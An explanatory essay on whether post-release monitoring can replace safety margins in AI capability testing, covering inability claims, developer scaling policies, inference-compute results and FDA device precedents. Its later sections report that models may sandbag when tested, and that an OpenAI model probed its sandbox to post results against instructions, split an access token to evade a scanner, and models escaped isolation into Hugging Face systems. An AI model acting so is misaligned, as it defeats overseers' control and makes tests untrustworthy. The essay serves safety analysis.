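# Can monitoring after release make up for thin safety margins in AI capability testing?

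## Capability margins before release and indicators after it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a power grid or making a biological weapon. If a model scores low enough, its developer may release it on the grounds that it lacks these abilities. But users sometimes find abilities that the tests missed. To guard against this, developers can leave a margin between the test result and the level that would count as dangerous, and they can monitor the model after release. People disagree about whether good monitoring lets a developer accept a smaller margin.

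In a hypothetical case, a developer scores its model on a hacking scale from 0 to 100. Experts have set the danger mark at 80, the score at which the model could guide a person with no security training through an attack on a water utility. The testers work on the model for some weeks and get a score of 60, which leaves a margin of 20 points. The developer has to decide whether that is enough. It also has a stronger version nearly ready, which scores 72, and some of its staff think a margin of 8 would be enough if the company closely monitored how people use the model.

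### The inability claim

The case for releasing the model at 60 rests on an inability claim, which is the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a specified serious harm, even without safeguards. A model that could plan the attack but refuses to, or that sits behind a filter that blocks such requests, does not satisfy this claim. Clymer and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Safety Cases* with the example of a robber and a diamond. An infant will not steal the diamond because he cannot walk yet, whereas a grown robber may fail to steal it only because he is in jail. An inability claim treats the model as being like the infant, so it should hold even if someone removed every restriction.

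Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers at the time relied largely on this argument, whether or not they spelled it out. They also showed how to build such an argument for hacking. The developer identifies the easiest routes to serious harm, such as a novice using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses safe stand-in tasks, such as puzzles that involve finding a hidden string in a deliberately flawed system, and measures how people of different skill levels score on them. If a novice using the model scores below a trained apprentice, the test does not refute the claim.

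The finished argument is usually a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. This is demanding for an AI model, because the claim that it is safe enough can become false when users find better ways of using it, even if its parameters have not changed since launch.

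### Elicitation, the gap and the margin

A capability score shows only what the testers managed to get from a model. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too if the testers asked badly. The score therefore depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do by prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computing time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It also concedes that there is always some further way to improve the score, which leaves testers with no clear point at which to stop.

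For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues suggest a working rule that testers give the model tools such as a web browser, add scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, act and check its work over many steps), fine-tune it, and keep revising this setup on a practice set until the failures look genuine and the gains tail off. Even then, determined users may later get more out of the model than the testers did, a difference called the elicitation gap. Part of the gap exists at release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have. A state's hackers may also have a private collection of software flaws to train it on, which no tester has seen. The rest of the gap appears later, as people invent new techniques. Clymer and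 colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as having substantially raised what existing models could do.

Researchers have measured the size of the gap only roughly, so a developer has to allow for it by estimate. In its simplest form the inability claim is then an inequality:

*R* + *A* < *T*

Here *R* is the strongest result before release, *A* is the allowance for later gains and *T* is the danger threshold. The elicitation margin is *T* − *R*, and the claim holds only while the real gap between what testers and users get from the model is smaller than that margin. Suppose that users eventually get 12 points more than the testers did. The model that scored 60 in testing reaches 72, which is still below the threshold, but the version that scored 72 reaches 84, so the developer has released a dangerous model that it sincerely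 believed was harmless.

Real scales are seldom so tidy. Clymer and colleagues would like developers to measure dangerous abilities on a continuous spectrum, and suggest testing a model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is then the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the dangerous task itself. This ranks the versions by difficulty, but the steps between them may not be even, so a margin of "8 points" may be larger or smaller than it looks.

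The terms also vary. Clymer and colleagues write of a "margin of safety". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the "safety buffer" in Google DeepMind's safety framework probably means much the same thing. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for the most advanced general-purpose models requires a "safety margin" that covers weak elicitation, later capability gains and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The last of these makes it broader than the elicitation margin.

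Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" in yet another sense, to describe how the company sets its classifiers, small AI systems that check requests to its Claude Fable 5 model and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band of refused but probably harmless requests is a classifier margin. It does not protect an inability claim, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic narrowed its classifier margin in August 2026 by retraining the classifier while the model was already in use. A developer that finds its elicitation margin too thin after release cannot adjust it this way, because that margin depends on what the model can do.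 The developer can restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, but adding safeguards means giving up the inability claim and arguing for safety in another way.

### Indicators after release

Makers of self-driving cars have a related problem, since they must argue that a vehicle is safe before it has encountered most of the situations it will face on the road. The standard UL 4600, published in its third edition as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires their makers to use safety performance indicators to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road.

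*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measure with a limit, tied to a named claim in the safety case. If a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, that figure can't serve as an indicator until someone has worked out what miss rate the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Ride smoothness is not a safety indicator if no safety claim depends on it. When a measure crosses its limit, the claim attached to it is false and the maker has to repair the safety argument. Some limits make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may fall within that limit.

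*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two features of the standard that matter for AI. First, a maker cannot rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm already done, such as collisions. It also needs leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which give warning before a serious loss. Second, an indicator that crosses its limit shows that the claim it tracks has failed, but the claim can also fail while the indicator stays within bounds.

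A field indicator for an AI model works in the same way. It is a quantity that the developer measures after release, with a preset limit, to see whether an assumption behind the release decision still holds. For the invented model at 60 the developer might choose these four, with limits that are as invented as the model:

| What the developer measures | Limit | Assumption under test |
|---|---|---|
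| Patterns in blocked requests | 50 accounts in a month pursue the same attack step by step | Few users are putting serious effort into misuse |
| Confirmed misuse | One real intrusion in which the model did something it had failed at in testing | Nobody has got beyond the tested level |
| Outside researchers' findings | A score above 68 on the same tasks | The testers were about as good as skilled outsiders |
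| Repeated tests with newer methods | A score above 68 in the developer's own laboratory | The allowance for later gains is still large enough |

Repeated tests bear most directly on an inability claim because they measure *R* again with better tools. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as elapsed time or a change in the computing power available to users. Outside researchers can also run these tests if they have the right access. The Code asks companies to give independent evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need this version because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that testers follow public leaderboards for new techniques, but warn that some people have reasons to keep their improvements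 private.

Blocked requests are weaker evidence for this purpose. Developers know them mostly from guarding models that are already capable, where each one may be an attack that the filter stopped. For a model that supposedly cannot do the harm, a blocked request shows only that somebody tried, not whether the model would have succeeded. A rise in such requests still matters, because the gap will probably open faster when more people are trying harder. Confirmed misuse is clear evidence, but it is a lagging indicator, because the model has already helped with a real intrusion by the time misuse crosses the limit in the table.

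### Whether monitoring earns a smaller margin

Few dispute that monitoring is useful. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that watching earlier models in use can teach developers about capabilities and risks. The European Commission published the EU's Code in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for both monitoring after release and a safety margin in the release decision, but it does not specify how much of one could substitute for the other.

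Monitoring is useful to the hypothetical developer if it catches anything at all, but that is not enough to justify a smaller margin. Releasing the version that scored 72 is justified only if the release, with monitoring, carries no more risk than the developer was originally prepared to accept. Monitoring may shorten the time during which the developer relies on a claim that has become false, which helps only if someone acts on the warning. It does not lower the test score, raise the danger mark or stop users from finding better methods.

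Clymer and colleagues briefly introduced the idea of trading safety margin for monitoring. They reason that testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task, so a developer must either show a margin wide enough that progress in scaffolding is unlikely to make the model dangerous, or monitor that progress. They add that the model's trained parameters must be secure, so that the developer can withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. A developer cannot withdraw a model from outsiders who hold a copy, even if monitoring shows that the danger is growing.

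Goemans and colleagues use margins and monitoring to address different problems. They propose cautious thresholds, which amount to a margin, to address the elicitation gap. They propose monitoring for new kinds of harm mainly to deal with novel attacks that no one could have tested for in advance, and they combine it with a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Under this arrangement, doing more of one does not obviously make up for doing less of the other. They also list the objections that harm may occur before anyone can respond and that a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

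The hypothetical developer could take one of three positions. The first is that monitoring can replace part of the margin, because a developer that notices capability gains early and acts on them needs a margin only for the gains that occur before it acts. The second is that the whole margin must be in place before release, and that monitoring is extra protection that does not reduce the margin required. The third is that monitoring can replace part of the margin only when the release is limited, so that the developer knows who has access, can watch what they do and can still withdraw the model.

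## How developers set the margin and why it is often thin

### The first written margins

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute" between the level at which its tests would raise an alarm and the level the company considered dangerous. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training computation. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

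Much of that buffer was for growth during training. A model just under the alarm level at one test could grow almost fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for anything the testers had missed. Anthropic also built some caution into the scoring. Its autonomy tests used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake web service to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm.

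The 2023 policy also covered cases where a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. The company expected to seldom have to withdraw such a model, because the margin made it likely that the model was still below the dangerous level. The margin therefore gave the company time to respond to what it learned after release, whereas with a thinner margin the same discovery would more often be an emergency.

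The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, had a similar structure. Google aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, which it estimated to mean a model two to two and a half times as large, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass before it came within one testing interval of a dangerous level. The minimum buffer was therefore as long as the interval between tests, so it covered growth until the next test but left no room for weak elicitation.

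Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be. The company also lengthened the three-month interval between tests to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

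By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a case-by-case argument had replaced a margin of fixed size. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning that get more out of a finished model. It left some headroom in case somebody fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing, but admitted that it could hardly estimate how much was needed. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

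Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses the word "buffer". It describes "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn Google when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google can base these thresholds on expert judgement as well as test scores. It may lower them or test more often if models are improving too fast for the buffer. It may also reset a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Resetting is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much margin a given model has. These settings matter a lot because Google relies on an inability claim when it considers a model an acceptable risk to release if the model reaches none of Google's listed capability levels.

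Most companies had written down less than this. The December 2025 assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on whether they explained how later enhancements affect their view of a model's capabilities. Seven scored 10% or less. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Microsoft earned its score by promising to retest models at least every six months to account for such enhancements. Five companies scored zero on whether their elicitation methods were thorough enough to match those of likely attackers. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual testing may be better or worse than what it has written down.

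### How much more an unchanged model can do

Developers who want to base the allowance for later gains on evidence could start with research from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers have measured how much a model's scores rise when only the computing budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of hard problems in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The researchers allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual budget. When an attempt grew too long for the model's working memory, the model summarised its earlier steps and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in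 half of the runs the researchers told it whether each answer was right. They also reused results from two hacking tests with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including hacking, and less in others. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports the Institute's finding that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. It also reports that success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones did, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate each new generation by more than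 the last.

These results probably understate what a determined user could get, because the researchers deliberately used only simple methods that work on any task. But telling a model when its answer is right is help that real users can't always give. This matters less for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

The clearest case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped. AISI reports that no model it tested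 could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with a danger mark of 80 stopped testing at one million tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 6 points. A user who spends 100 million tokens gains 12 points, as in the earlier example, which takes only the version that scored 72 past the mark. A state that could usefully spend 10 billion would gain 24 points and take both versions past it. On a curve like this, the developer can't choose the right margin until it decides whose token budget the margin has to cover. In its 2026 framework, Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk.

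Some models gain very little from a higher token limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of limits for two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. A much higher limit improved one model's success rate only negligibly, even though that model usually used all its tokens on the tasks it failed. It seems to have used them on unproductive approaches.

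A flat curve can also come from the way the test was run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished Cybench runs to calculate how the models would have scored with a lower spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score barely changed, but its original run already had a low limit, so the result can't show how it would score with a higher one. A developer can therefore use a flat curve to support an inability claim only if it kept testing well past the point where the curve flattened.

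Someone who has a copy of a model's parameters can get more from it by retraining it for the harmful task, as well as by using more computing power. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) noted that a single enhancement often helps with a narrow range of tasks, and that it was unclear how broadly several combined would help. It recommended tracking how quickly the best enhancements improve, partly so that developers could design their safety buffers around that rate. Anthropic's 2025 policy still measured such progress in calendar months because the company had no better measure.

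### Why margins have thinned

To support an inability claim, developers need a test that the model fails, and they are running out of such tests. AISI has a collection of narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a human 12 hours. Two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with a modest limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could not tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on harder tasks, because its collection had none. A test that a model passes this reliably gives only a lower limit for *R* in the inequality *R* + *A* < *T*, so nobody can calculate the margin from it.

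Biology tests have the same problem. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. Passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either, since a model may know a lot of biology without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon.

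Better evidence takes longer to gather than a launch schedule allows. Anthropic supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Under its 2025 policy, the company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. Automated tests can be completed in a month, but models now pass them.

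The danger threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and it could sometimes tell that a model was close to a threshold but not whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, and wrote in the changelog of the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was whether it would count as crossing the threshold if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic decided that it would not. There may be good reasons for that choice, but a developer that is still deciding where *T* lies can't say how far below it a model is.

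Models may also recognise that they are being tested and could then deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The measured score would be too low, and a larger token budget might not correct it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard for ruling out sabotage by its own models but does not guarantee it, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Google now tracks stealth and situational awareness, which includes a model's grasp of its own circumstances, as a capability with its own threshold. If a model hid an ability from testers but used it for customers, monitoring after release would provide the first evidence of it. This possibility weakens the case for relying on the margin and gives developers another reason to monitor.

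### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic responded to these problems by rewriting its policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, it had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, identifies the removal of this promise as a central change. Anthropic also dropped its series of increasingly strict safeguards for more capable future models. Some of the demanding measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

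Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. If it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can make a strong safety argument, it promises to delay until it matches their standard.

The new policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Developers already publish a system card with most new models, describing its abilities and test results. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company releases a significantly more capable model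 between reports, it must publish an explanation of how that model changes the analysis. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the report's public version leaves out significant information.

Under the 2025 policy, stronger safeguards applied automatically if Anthropic failed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under version 3.0, where Anthropic doesn't already have safeguards in place, it can instead report that the margin is thin or unknown and give its reasons for continuing.

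Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also feared that a company acting alone could not meet the requirements for the most capable models, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model parameters is "currently not possible".

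The main criticism is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release would not cause the same reaction. They add that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let its promise appear more binding than it was. Since 2024 the policy had included a clause allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also object that Anthropic largely assesses itself. In April 2026 the company partly addressed this by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

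Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post on the day of its release. He argued that the old rules distorted the company's judgement of risk, because if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means a pause or an enormous expense, staff are under pressure to find that it hasn't. He also thought that a company pausing alone would look alarmist, convince few people and encourage its competitors. He denied that Anthropic would now go ahead whatever the risk, saying it would have to explain any high-risk release in a Risk Report. Williams and Freund largely accept the justification for the change, and would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not carry out.

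Karnofsky's argument about incentives also applies to the elicitation margin. The same company measures *R*, sets the margin and loses money if the model does not meet it, so a strict margin may tempt the company to test less aggressively. Relaxing the rule reduces that temptation, but it also removes the point at which a bad result would stop the release, and a Risk Report written by the company does not replace that check.

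### When no thick margin can be shown

Testing for longer can sometimes give a developer a thicker margin, but it can't lower the model's true ability, and better elicitation usually raises *R*, which makes the margin smaller. Further testing helps mainly by reducing uncertainty, so that the developer needs a smaller allowance for what it may have missed. If the available tests are too easy, or the threshold is unclear, more testing may not reduce that uncertainty before the next model is ready.

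Anthropic anticipated in its 2025 policy that there could be a long period when it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk. In biology, it responded by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution from May 2025. This let it keep releasing models, but it had to give up the claim that they lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

A developer that has no such safeguards, or can't show that they work, has fewer options. Suppose the hypothetical company spends another three months on the version that scored 72, and the score doesn't change, so the margin is still 8 points. If the company insists on 20, it can't release this model, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. If it accepts 8 and relies on monitoring to make up for the other 12, it risks users improving the model's performance by more than 8 points before it notices.

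## The view that monitoring can stand in for part of the margin

### Iterative deployment

A developer that accepts the margin of 8 is betting that, after release, it will learn what it needs to know in time to act. The best-known defence of learning after release comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which calls the practice iterative deployment. It releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses its experience with each to make the next safer.

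OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. The company once expected AI to leap suddenly from toy problems to transforming the world. On that view, it made sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks it can learn about the next model from the current one, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, though, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

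Critics think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said the post tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. An elicitation margin instead puts the burden of proof on the developer.

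*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) restated the company's position. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one internal evaluation, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), found one and posted them there. Earlier models had given up in that situation. On another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

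OpenAI paused access, turned these incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but that evaluations before deployment "remain essential". The incidents mainly concern what the model was inclined to do, but they also bear on claims about what it cannot do, because the model failed at first and then succeeded by persisting.

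OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the work between testing and monitoring in more detail. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model now moves from research to employee use to outside release, and must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI also monitors most uses of its leading models, inside and outside the company.

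The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's safety checks before and after a public release. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using it. Outside parties also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users who are trying to mount cyberattacks, build biological weapons or copy the model. They can combine information from several accounts, which a filter judging one request at a time can't do.

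In this account, OpenAI adds monitoring without reducing its testing. EconoTimes reports that the company held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it accepts slower releases in order to get stronger evidence. OpenAI is the company best known for learning from release, but in September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer even continues a major training run.

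Much of OpenAI's monitoring also supports its safeguards rather than an inability claim. *Path to Astra* put the Astra model at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI can't make an inability claim about hacking for such a model. A developer that wants to use similar monitoring to justify a thin elicitation margin must show that the monitoring would reveal when a supposedly incapable model becomes capable.

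### What users find and testers miss

The first argument for this view is that millions of users can find problems that a small team of testers would probably miss. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a certain way of getting dangerous help from a model. A team of 50 testers, no better at this than ordinary users, would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Among ten million users, about 100 would find it. Developers can therefore learn some things about a model only after release, however careful the testers were.

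This is a good reason to monitor, but it also implies that the elicitation gap is larger for a popular model, which is a reason for a wider margin. The developer learns of the method only after some users have it, and if the margin was thin, those users may already have pushed the model past the danger threshold. The argument supports a smaller margin only if the developer can release the model to a few users first and stop before the number grows. Developers can also find some surprises without outside users, as OpenAI did with the hole in its sandbox.

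### Measurements in place of a guess

The argument from measurement has more force. Without monitoring, a developer has to guess how much users will improve on the test result over the whole time the model is available. With monitoring, it can follow the improvement and step in before the model reaches the danger mark. In the inequality *R* + *A* < *T*, the allowance *A* has two parts:

*A* = *D* + *g* × *t*

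Here *D* is the gap that already exists on the day of release, *g* is the rate at which users' methods improve, and *t* is how long the developer has to rely on its original test. Monitoring shortens *t* from the model's whole lifetime to the detection lag (the time before the developer notices a dangerous capability or use) plus the response time (the time it then takes to put in place a measure that lowers the risk).

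Suppose *D* is 4 points, users gain 1 point a month and the model will be on sale for a year. The allowance is then 16 points, so the version that scored 60 is safe to release and the version that scored 72 is not. If the developer can notice a gain within a month and restrict the model two weeks later, the allowance falls to 5.5 points, which is within the second version's margin of 8. Unlike the argument from the number of users, this reasoning directly supports a smaller margin.

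The calculation also shows that monitoring can do little about *D*, because the 12 points a user could gain from a larger token budget are available on the first day, however quickly the developer reacts. It assumes that gains arrive steadily, but a new technique that adds 10 points at once would use up the margin before anyone could respond. Monitoring therefore replaces only part of the guess, because the developer must still estimate the gap at release and the largest likely jump.

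A related argument is that test results go out of date, and continuous testing keeps the evidence current. Repeated tests shorten *t*, so they support a smaller margin to the extent shown in the calculation above.

Some developers also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum lists such "bug bounty" programmes among the ways to check whether safeguards work, but they provide much less evidence about inability. A jailbreak shows that the model can be made to answer. A developer claiming inability already assumes that it will, and claims only that the answer would not be good enough to cause the harm. A programme that paid people to make the model complete a task it had failed in testing would be a better test of that claim.

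Monitoring may do more to justify a thinner margin on the next model. By turning the long-running model's failures into tests, OpenAI made its future test results more trustworthy, and a developer with better tests can reasonably leave a smaller margin for what those tests miss. This is close to the benefit claimed for iterative deployment. But this argument doesn't justify a thin margin on the first model, and OpenAI itself cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

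### What a wide margin costs

A wide safety margin keeps useful models from the public. OpenAI makes this point about cybersecurity in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It says there is now a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help defenders find and repair flaws before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. If other developers will soon spread that ability anyway, a careful developer that delays release may leave everyone less safe.

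That may be a reason to accept more risk, but it would apply equally if the developer had no monitoring. Monitoring matters to the argument only if it keeps the extra risk small, which depends on *D*, *g* and *t*.

Defenders are also an awkward example for an inability claim, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. A model too weak to help a serious attacker will often be of limited use to a serious defender. OpenAI addresses this by giving vetted defenders stronger abilities through a programme called Daybreak, and it runs a similar one for life scientists, called Rosalind. These programmes help defenders without a general release on a thin margin, but they don't help a teacher or an accountant who would have benefited from a better model. Such people lose out under a wider margin, and how much they lose depends on how much better the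 stronger version is and how long they have to wait for it.

### Medical devices approved on partial evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes accepts less evidence before approving a medical device in return for more afterwards. Its guidance *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) sets out when it does so. The law already required the agency to consider whether controls after approval could reduce the data it needed on a device's effectiveness. The guidance also lets makers postpone answering some safety questions, particularly about rare or long-term harm. The standard for approval is unchanged, so a maker must still give reasonable assurance at the time of approval that the device is safe and effective.

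The FDA takes this approach with pacemaker leads, the wires that carry signals to and from the heart. A lead may stay in the body for ten years, and many mechanical failures appear only after several years. Waiting for complete data would keep new leads from patients for most of a decade, so the FDA approves them with one or two years of data and requires a study that follows 1,000 patients for up to five years after approval.

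In the 1980s some contact lenses were approved for 30 days of continuous wear, until a study linked long wear to severe corneal infections and companies cut the limit to seven days. When makers wanted 30 days again for a new material, the infections were too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. The FDA proposed a large trial before approval to look for milder problems, and a study after approval covering about 5,000 patient-years of use.

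The FDA attaches conditions to postponing data. It is most willing to allow this for types of device it understands well, and it wants more evidence before approval for a completely new design than for a minor change. A maker may wait until after approval to confirm that a protective measure works, but only if the FDA's judgement that the device's benefits outweigh its risks does not fundamentally depend on that measure. The FDA can order the later studies and withdraw approval if the maker fails to finish them on time. Breaches can also lead to seizure of the product, court orders or fines. The label should describe the remaining uncertainty. The FDA warns in its guidance that relying more on later data could undermine patient safety if the data don't arrive in time.

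The FDA applied the policy selectively. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces Progress Regarding Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for PMAs* (2015) reports that the agency had reviewed 69% of the relevant device categories (product codes) by the end of 2014. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Guidance Allows Limited Foreign Data To Approve Devices With Postmarket Caveat* (2015) reports that some data collection might move to after approval in 21 categories.

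In principle, the precedent supports letting monitoring stand in for part of the margin, but the hypothetical developer would struggle to meet these conditions. Its stronger version is new in what it can do, which is what matters here. And because the developer is relying on monitoring to make the release acceptable, the rule on protective measures would require it to show before release that the monitoring works.

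### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004, shows how long a regulator can take to act on bad news about a product already in use. The later guidance on devices never applied to Vioxx because it was a drug, and the FDA had not knowingly accepted thin evidence in exchange for monitoring.

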